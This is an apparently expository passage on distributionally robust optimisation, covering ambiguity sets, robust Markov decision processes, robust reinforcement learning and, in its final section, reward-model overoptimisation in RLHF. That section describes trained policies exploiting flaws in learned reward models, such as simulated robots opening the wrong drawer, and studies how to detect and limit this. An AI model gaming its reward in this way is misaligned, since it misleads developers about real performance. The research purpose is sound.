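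$$W(P,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_\gamma\,|Z-\hat Z|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the ways of pairing a draw $Z$ from $P$ with a draw $\hat Z$ from $\hat P$. Turning one ordinary day in ten into a match day moves a tenth of the probability by 100 units, a distance of 10. Adding 10 units to every day's demand is also a distance of 10. A ball around the records contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, including values that nobody has recorded. In the image example the true picture is at a distance of 30.7 from the low-contrast copy and the dark one at 84.0, so a ball can include the first without the second.

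The worst case looks hard to find, since nature can choose from infinitely many distributions. For a loss $\ell$ and records $z_1,\dots,z_n$, Gao and Kleywegt prove a dual formula with one unknown price $\lambda$:

$$\max_{W(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda|z-z_i|\big]\Big\}.$$

Each record moves to the point that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved. When a worst-case distribution exists, at least one such distribution moves each record to a single point, except that one record may be split between two points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for many piecewise linear losses, the whole calculation is a linear program.

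This protection can leave the decision unchanged. In the shop with three match days in ten, the worst-case distribution lowers demand on days when the shop had enough stock. Each unit of lost demand costs the shop 10 euros, whether it ordered 80 or 180. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces the expected profit of both orders by $10\varepsilon$ euros, and 180 remains the best choice for any radius up to 56 units. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.03 would change the order to 80.

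A Wasserstein set matters when some decisions are more exposed to movement than others. A fund with portfolio weights $w$ earns $w^\top R$ when the returns are $R$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving the returns by a distance $\delta$ lowers its earnings by at most $\delta\|w\|$. Moving every record by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction achieves the limit, so if nothing restricts the possible returns,

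$$\min_{W(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[w^\top R]=w^\top\bar R-\varepsilon\|w\|,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average recorded return. The penalty is smallest when the fund spreads its money evenly. Suppose two shares have average returns of 8% and 7%, and $\varepsilon$ is 5 percentage points. Putting everything into the first share has a worst-case return of 3%, while an even split has one of about 4%.

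Predictive models have the same property. If a linear model has coefficients $\theta$ and its loss is the absolute error, moving the inputs by an average of $\varepsilon$ increases the loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. This bound is a regularisation penalty, and in the robust interpretation its weight $\varepsilon$ is the average distance the inputs may move.

### Choosing the radius

One approach is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The worst-case profit is then a valid lower bound with the same probability. This bound holds for all decisions at once, including the one the optimiser selects, so the winner's curse does not invalidate it.

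A Wasserstein ball needs a lot of data to be both small and likely to contain the true distribution. When the uncertain quantity has $d>2$ dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ with the number of records $n$, according to a theorem that Kuhn and colleagues cite. A shop that orders ten products together would need 1,024 times as many records to halve the radius. The theorem also assumes that extreme values are very rare, and its constants depend on how rare. For linear prediction models, a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ can be enough, because only one combination of the inputs matters.

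Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also object that the analyst picks a confidence level such as 95% without looking at the data or the objective, and that there is no reason to expect that level to give good decisions. They cite examples in which decisions based on conventional levels performed poorly on new data.

A confidence level also covers only sampling noise. Suppose 10% of the shop's last hundred days were match days. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.0135 gives the 95% bound on its mean profit. If a second team then raises the share to 30%, the new distribution has a divergence of 0.154 from the old one, more than eleven times the radius. Widening the set would not help this shop either, because its order of 80 already earns 640 euros however many matches there are. The worst case therefore gives the shop no reason to order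 more, and it would miss the 100 euros a day that a larger order could now add.

The usual alternative is cross-validation, which means trying several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out records. These records come from the same period as the rest, so the test measures how much caution helps against sampling noise, not how well it protects against a shift. If the analyst then reports the best held-out result as the expected profit, the winner's curse again biases the estimate upward. The gain may also be too small to detect. Gotoh and colleagues note that a robust decision may have a lower average cost on new data than the nominal one, but that this is not guaranteed and any advantage is likely to be small.

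They argue that average cost is the wrong test because the method is meant to reduce the harm from model error. They propose measuring that harm directly, by how fast the worst-case expected cost rises as the radius grows from zero. For Kullback-Leibler and similar divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation, which limits how much probability can move but not where, the sensitivity is the gap between the highest and lowest cost.

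In the shop with three match days in ten, ordering 180 has a mean profit of 740 euros and a standard deviation of 458. Ordering 130 has a mean of 690 and a standard deviation of 229, and ordering 80 has a mean of 640 and no variation. The owner can decide how much average profit to give up in exchange for less variation. She can also try to improve the options themselves, and Gotoh and colleagues suggest contracts under which a supplier takes back unsold stock. A refund of 1 euro a unit would raise the profit from the largest order to 540 euros on ordinary days and cut its standard deviation to 412.

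Their measure describes small errors around the nominal model, so it is of little use for judging a large shift. It also leaves the analyst to choose the shape of the set. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) learn that shape in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits movement equally in all directions, although only some directions increase the loss. Their method penalizes movement in those directions more heavily, subject to a constraint on the estimated probability that the set contains the true distribution. They estimate that probability by resampling the same records that shape the set, so the estimate is less reliable than a check on fresh data.

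### The dispute with Bayesians

A Bayesian would put a probability on each candidate distribution and maximise the average payoff, rather than choose a set. Suppose the shop considers every share of match days from 10% to 50% equally plausible. The average share is 30%, so the Bayesian orders 180 and expects 740 euros. The worst case is 10%, so the robust shop orders 80 and earns 640. It gives up an average of 100 euros a day to protect itself against shares in the lowest quarter of the range, from 10% to 20%.

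The Bayesian can also object that worst-case reasoning makes beliefs depend on prices. Scarf's order of 122.5 is an optimal order if demand is 85 with probability 80% and 160 with probability 20%. If the wholesale price rises from 2 to 5 euros, the worst-case distribution becomes 70 or 130 with equal probability. Customers have not changed, so a shop that acted on beliefs about them would have no reason to switch distributions.

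Defenders of worst-case reasoning reply that the shop may have no good grounds for any single prior. If the shop had thought shares near 10% more likely, bringing the average down to 15%, the Bayesian would also order 80. Gao and Kleywegt add that some decisions concern events that happen once or never, and these events may have no true distribution to estimate.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment supports this reply. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and blue would each need a chance below one half in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to one. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave conditions on preferences under which a person acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over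 a set of priors. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same formula.

Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of this aversion from financial markets, brain scans and even rhesus macaques. This shows that the aversion is widespread, but not that a shop should adopt it. A Bayesian can answer that the unknown proportions are no reason to avoid the second urn, because anyone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back wins half the time, whatever the urn contains. The shop can't deal with its unknown probabilities as simply, because its two orders are not symmetric.

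Robust satisficing, which Yakov Ben-Haim has long advocated, requires neither a prior nor a radius. The decision-maker sets a target $\tau$ and looks for the decision that meets it over the largest range of distributions:

$$\max_x\ \max\Big\{r\ge0:\ \min_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb E_P[u(x,Z)]\ge\tau\Big\},$$

where $D$ is any measure of distance from the nominal model. If the owner needs 640 euros a day to cover her costs, ordering 80 meets the target however rare matches become, while any larger order fails if fewer than 20% of days have one. If she needs 700, ordering 80 can never meet the target, and ordering 180 meets it as long as at least 26% of days are match days. The rule suits an owner who has a real target, such as a loan payment. If she has to invent one, the choice between 640 and 700 settles the order just as a prior or a radius would have done.

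## Planning over time when the dynamics are uncertain

So far, each decision has been independent of the others. The shop orders in the morning, sells during the day and starts afresh the next morning. Other decisions change the situation in which the next one is made. If a workshop runs a machine too hard today, it may have no machine tomorrow, so an error in the estimated chance of a breakdown affects every later period.

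The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of moving to each next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A reward that arrives $t$ periods from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The value of a state is the highest expected discounted total that a policy can earn from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

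$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

Suppose the workshop can run its machine fast or slowly. Each period, running it fast earns 1 (thousand euros) and breaks it for good with probability 0.05. Running it slowly earns 0.6 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of always running it fast satisfies $v=1+0.9\times0.95\,v$, so $v=1/0.145=6.90$. Always running it slowly is worth $0.6/0.1=6.0$, so the workshop should run the machine fast.

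### The robust Bellman equation

Now suppose the workshop knows only that the chance of a breakdown lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Let $\mathcal P_{sa}$ be the set of transition probabilities that it considers possible for action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation finds the worst of these for each action and then picks the action whose worst case is best:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

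At a breakdown probability of 0.10, always running fast is worth $1/0.19=5.26$, less than the 6.0 from running slowly, so running slowly becomes the better choice. Under the nominal model, this robust choice lowers the value by 0.90, from 6.90 to 6.0. The two speeds are equally good at a breakdown probability of 0.074.

The workshop can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts with any guess for the values, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. Starting from zero, the working machine's value develops like this:

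| Round | Fast, at worst | Slow | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 4.47 | 4.46 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| 60 | 5.85 | 5.99 | 5.99 |

Round $t$ gives the value of a machine with $t$ periods left. With nine or fewer periods left, running fast is better even in the worst case, because there is little future income to lose.

The iteration converges because each round brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a fixed action and fixed transition probabilities, the bracket in the equation then differs by at most $\gamma d$, because the probabilities add up to one. Taking the minimum and maximum cannot widen this gap, because if every candidate changes by at most $\gamma d$, so do the smallest and the largest. The update leaves the true value unchanged, so each round multiplies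 the error of any other guess by at most $\gamma$. In the example, the first error is 6, and it must be below 0.01 after 61 rounds. Convergence is slower when the discount factor is closer to one. Cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes up to 66 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 688 at 0.99.

### What independence buys and costs

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst transition for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the uncertainty set allows all those worst cases to occur together. An sa-rectangular set does, because it is a product of separate sets for each state and action, $\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa}$. An s-rectangular set, $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, can link the transitions of different actions in the same state, but not those of different states.

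Independence across states makes dynamic programming possible, which means solving a long problem one state and one period at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that this works because, once the workshop has fixed its policy, nature faces its own Markov decision process, with transition probabilities as its actions. The workshop can choose an action in one state without limiting its choices in the others, and in a rectangular set nature has the same freedom. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a 2024 result showing that these two structures are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming when the rewards are unrestricted.

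A rectangular set can be too pessimistic because it allows the worst case everywhere at once. Suppose summer and winter periods alternate, and the machine contains a part whose alloy is unknown. Some alloys soften in heat and others turn brittle in cold. The breakdown probability lies between 0.02 and 0.10 in each season, but the two probabilities always add up to 0.12. In the worst case, the current season has the higher risk and the next one the lower. Always running fast is then worth 6.34, which is better than running slowly. A rectangular set ignores the link between the seasons and allows 0.10 in both, so the robust value of running fast is again 5.26 and the workshop runs its machine slowly unnecessarily.

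Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measure this excess by volume. If the plausible models form a ball, the smallest rectangular set around it is like a cube, and the fraction of its volume that the ball fills shrinks exponentially with the number of states. A ball fills 79% of the square around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% of the cube in ten. The rest of the volume is towards the corners, where many errors are large at once, and they consider this combination very unlikely. That assumption is reasonable if the errors come from separate small samples, but not if they have a common cause, like the wet weather that made every crate in the van heavier.

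### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for a fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on round trips. A traveller moves between $n$ towns connected by one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to her home town. Nature chooses the probability with which she takes each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to one, as always, but so must those on the roads into it, which links the choices in different towns.

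Under this rule, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ periods, so nature cannot push the traveller's value below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It can reach that figure only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case value would therefore show whether such a trip exists. That problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large cases quickly. The traveller makes no decisions in this proof, so the difficulty comes entirely from nature's choices.

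### When to randomise or remember

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the same holds with sa-rectangular uncertainty sets. With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to randomise.

Suppose the workshop can run its machine fast on any of three brands of oil. It estimates a breakdown probability of 0.05 for each and believes that the true probabilities exceed these estimates by at most 0.05 in total. If it always uses the same brand, in the worst case the whole error falls on that brand, and the value is 5.26. If it picks a brand at random each period, the average breakdown probability is at most 0.067 and the value is at least 6.25, which is better than running slowly. Under an sa-rectangular set, all three brands could have a breakdown probability of 0.10 at once, and randomising would not help.

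Randomising can be hard to justify to the people affected, as Grand-Clément notes for medical treatment. The best probabilities can also be irrational, even when the inputs are simple. One of his examples has two states, and its inputs are all whole numbers except for a discount factor of ½, but the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 73%.

Remembering the past can also help. In another of his examples, a buyer chooses between two suppliers in every second period. One always delivers good parts, worth 1 each, and the other never does, but the buyer doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin every time guarantees an expected total of 2.37. Tossing a coin once, then staying with that supplier if the part was good and switching if it was bad, guarantees 4.29. This advantage disappears if the possible models also include every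 mixture of the two cases, because each supplier could then deliver good parts half the time and the first delivery would reveal nothing useful.

| Uncertainty set (closed) | What the best policy may need |
|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | One fixed action per state |
| s-rectangular, mixtures allowed | Randomising |
| s-rectangular, mixtures not allowed | Randomising and memory |
| General | Randomising and memory, and may be NP-hard to evaluate |

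### Recent algorithms and smaller sets

Robust policy iteration computes the worst-case value of the current policy, improves the policy, and repeats until no improvement is possible. It can therefore reach the exact answer, which value iteration only approaches. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time for sa-rectangular sets described by linear constraints when the discount factor is fixed. The general version of the algorithm solves a linear program at each step, and the known bounds on the time needed to solve it depend on how many digits the inputs have.

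A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids that dependence, since its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the uncertainty set limits how much each individual probability can change. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends the result to sets of other shapes, including Wasserstein balls, and writes the whole robust problem as a single linear program. Both results are for sa-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor. A similar linear program that stayed small for every discount factor would settle a long-standing open problem about a class of games.

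These results concern worst-case computing time. Ho and colleagues report a more practical speed-up for s-rectangular sets, which give nature one shared budget for all the actions in a state, as in the oil example. For a candidate value, their method computes the smallest change that would bring each action down to that value, then adds up the changes. The lowest candidate that fits the budget is the answer for that round. In the oil example, bringing each brand down to 6.25 takes an increase of 0.0167, and the three increases use up the budget of 0.05. Ho and colleagues found the method several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the ordinary problem.

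A budget across states would reduce caution further. Shie Mannor and colleagues proposed uncertainty sets with such a budget in 2016, including one in which only a limited number of states deviate from the nominal model, similar to the budgeted sets of Bertsimas and Sim. Kumar and colleagues limit the total size of the change across all states and actions. They show that the resulting set is a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget, and use this to compute the worst case for a fixed policy. They argue that the usual hardness proof does not apply, because that proof relies on sets with many linear constraints. This doesn't prove that a fast algorithm exists, and they call the problem only "potentially tractable". Their set must be small enough that no probability becomes negative. Taken literally, this excludes any model that gives some transition zero probability,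 such as a broken machine repairing itself.

Another way to be less cautious is to treat the transition probabilities as random, with a partly known distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) solves such problems for moment sets and Wasserstein sets when the states are independent. Suppose the breakdown risk varies independently from period to period between 0.02 and 0.10, and the workshop knows that its average is between 0.04 and 0.06. Running fast is then worth at least 6.49, so the workshop can run fast without relying on a single estimate.

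### Estimating the set from samples

The range from 0.02 to 0.10 is roughly the 95% confidence interval after 7 breakdowns in 140 periods of running similar machines fast. After 70 breakdowns in 1,400 periods, the interval would narrow to about 0.04 to 0.06. Running fast would then be worth about 6.4 at worst, and the robust choice would match the nominal one.

As with ambiguity sets, the worst-case value is a valid lower bound with 95% confidence if the set contains the true probabilities with that confidence. But this requires every interval to contain its true probability simultaneously. With 1,000 combinations of states and actions, about 50 separate 95% intervals would miss theirs. Making all of them hold together with 95% confidence requires intervals about twice as wide, which makes the bound even more conservative than rectangularity alone does.

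The analyst can instead protect against a shift after deployment by using a set of models whose size is chosen in advance. More data then makes the centre of the set more accurate but does not shrink the set. In 2023 Laixi Shi and colleagues studied how many samples it takes to learn a robust policy in this setting when a simulator can supply transitions from any state. If the set limits total variation, learning the robust policy takes no more samples than learning the ordinary one, but it can take far more with another common measure, the chi-squared divergence. Learning from logged data is harder, because the logs may lack the actions that the new policy would take.

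### Robust reinforcement learning with neural networks

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, often in a simulator. A walking robot's state includes the position and speed of every joint. There are too many possible states to list, so a neural network has to estimate their values.

For some sets, the inner minimum reduces to a simple penalty. If the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most $\beta$, the worst case lowers the expected value of the next state by

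$$\frac\beta2\Big(\max_{s'}v(s')-\min_{s'}v(s')\Big),$$

as long as no probability becomes negative. For the machine, $\beta=0.10$ gives a reduction of $0.05v$, which is the effect of raising the breakdown probability from 0.05 to 0.10. Ho and colleagues warn that a fast method from 2021, based on penalties of this kind, allows "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to one, which can make the policy too cautious. Applied to the broken machine, the formula above would give it a −5% chance of working again and a value below zero.

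Another approach trains a second network, the adversary, to act as nature. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues had an adversary push simulated robots while the robots learned to move. The resulting policies handled changes in mass and friction better than policies from ordinary training. This method lacks the guarantee of the robust Bellman equation because the adversary may fail to find the worst push.

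Safety limits cause a further problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that must keep to such limits under every allowed transition. The usual method turns each limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight. The paper gives a small example in which no set of weights closes the gap between the penalised problem and the original one, so methods that rely on closing it lose their guarantee. The paper's algorithm uses no penalty weights. In tests on a grid world and a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, it performed well under model uncertainty, while the non-robust version could break the limits in the worst case. Both tasks are small, so the results are weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on large systems.

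Researchers have often tested robust methods on one kind of disturbance in an environment of their own choosing. Robust Gymnasium, which Shangding Gu and colleagues released in 2025, provides more than sixty tasks in robotics, safe control and multi-agent problems, and lets users disturb the dynamics, the rewards, the actions or what the policy observes. The team found significant weaknesses in all the standard and robust algorithms it tested, so an algorithm's success against one kind of disturbance is weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

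### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulators with different settings, such as friction, mass or delay, to maximise its average result. If the workshop's simulators spread the breakdown probability evenly between 0.02 and 0.10, running fast is worth 6.62 on average and running slowly is worth 6.0, so domain randomisation would produce a policy that runs fast. In about a third of the simulators, those with a breakdown probability above 0.074, running fast does worse than running slowly, by up to 0.74.

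Choosing between the average and the worst case repeats the dispute between Bayesians and their critics, because the mix of simulators is a prior. As a compromise, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies in 2016 on only the worst share of simulated runs, which applies conditional value at risk to simulators. Under this rule, the workshop would run its machine slowly unless it averaged over more than about 62% of its simulators.

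One practical advantage of averaging is that it works easily with policies that have a memory. In 2019 OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, widening the range of simulator settings whenever the policy could handle the current range. The policy's memory let it adapt to the particular hand and cube, much as the buyer learns which supplier to use. On the real hand, it succeeded in 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles.

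Neither approach protects against an effect that is missing from every simulator. For example, if running the machine slowly let dirt build up and eventually broke it, and no simulator included this, the workshop's robust choice would also fail.

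## Optimising against a learned reward or from logged data

The workshop knew what its machine earned in each period. In many systems, the reward also comes from a model, because nobody can write down a formula for it. For example, developers of language models (programs that generate text) ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. They use these preferences to fit a reward model that scores any answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

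Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to fit the scores. If $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

so an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons. Developers fit the rewards to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Optimising the fitted scores brings back the winner's curse, so the developer has to decide how hard to optimise and how far to discount answers that the data do not cover.

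### What a divergence penalty does

The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the language model before this training. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and leave the prompt out of the notation. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is its price. To solve this, define

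$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. Statisticians call this reweighting of $\pi_0$ an exponential tilt. The same formula with a minus sign appeared in the shop example, where nature was penalised for making bad days more likely.

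Suppose the reward model gives 99% of reference answers a score of 1, and they are worth 1. The other 1% have a flaw that raises their score to 4, but they are worth −1.

| $\beta$ | Flawed share | Learned score | True value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.51 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.41 | −0.61 | 3.20 |

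True value falls from the start because the ordinary answers are all equally good, so choosing among them gains nothing. Light optimisation raises true value whenever the learned and true rewards are positively correlated among the reference answers. If the ordinary answers varied in quality with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model scored them correctly, true value would rise before it fell.

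### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out a tenth of these pairs and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

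They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example above, the best of 64 answers is flawed 47% of the time. If no scores tie, an answer at quantile $u$ of the scores becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives a divergence of $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

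With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. The researchers chose it from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, as did more data, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a budget that suits one method does not suit the other. Adding a divergence penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

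The experiments used GPT-3-generation models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too.

### How far a given amount of data allows one to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with divergence $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Also, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others, and the best of $2M$ normal rewards is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above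 the mean. Together these give

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence budget should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$. With 500 times as much data, the useful budget rises by only $\log500$, or 6.2.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain with exact labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the root fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for this exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with real training and human preferences to future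 work.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A harmful behaviour can also grow while true performance is still improving. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's run from camera images and an instruction. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

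| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The tilt formula explains the pattern, because under light optimisation an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs, so training replaced low-scoring runs with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

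The usual accuracy check did not reveal this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.85, because the robot achieved little in most failures. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the probability was 0.54, barely above chance.

Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check to run before training. The developer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and scores every run. If the average score of a harmful outcome exceeds that of the runs it could replace, optimisation will probably make it more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one stacking task, it correctly predicted an increase in a failure that rose from 20% to 69% of runs. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after Robometer training, compared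 with 10.0% after training on task completion.

The check covers only harms that someone has thought to label, and the evidence comes from two tasks. The researchers also found a fix for policies trained in simulation. They returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting place, re-rendered the images and scored the new ones. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

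### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of held-out pairs that it ranks correctly. Suppose the ordinary answers in the earlier example differ slightly in quality and the model ranks them all correctly. It errs only when it compares a flawed answer with an ordinary one, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet at $\beta=0.5$ the policy gives flawed answers 80% of the time. If flawed answers were ten times rarer, accuracy would be 99.8%, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.36 would again make 80% of the policy's answers flawed.

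The accuracy figure describes answers from the reference policy. If the new policy makes no answer more than $C$ times as likely as before, then

$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r|\le C\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}|\hat r-r|.$$

In the example, the average error is 0.05 under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.5$, flawed answers are 80 times as likely, and the average error rises to 4.0. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But a model with a low error on its own data can still produce a policy with large regret, which they attribute mainly to the shift in distribution during optimisation.

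Benchmarks have the same weakness. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide for best-of-$n$ but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, where the training set-up also matters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on a benchmark with how they rank by the results of using them. The rank correlation for its own benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-$n$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

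It is better to test the reward model on answers the policy produces during training, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these are the answers it will have to judge. Developers can also collect new comparisons of these answers and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

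### Errors too large for the penalty

A divergence penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose this probability is $1/t^2$. A policy could raise the share of answers with errors above 100 from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which adds about 2 to the average score at a divergence of 0.036. Raising the share with errors above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 10,000 also adds about 2, but at a divergence of only 0.0008. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0008 could add at most 0.04.

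Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, yet have no better true value than it does. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. They concede that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

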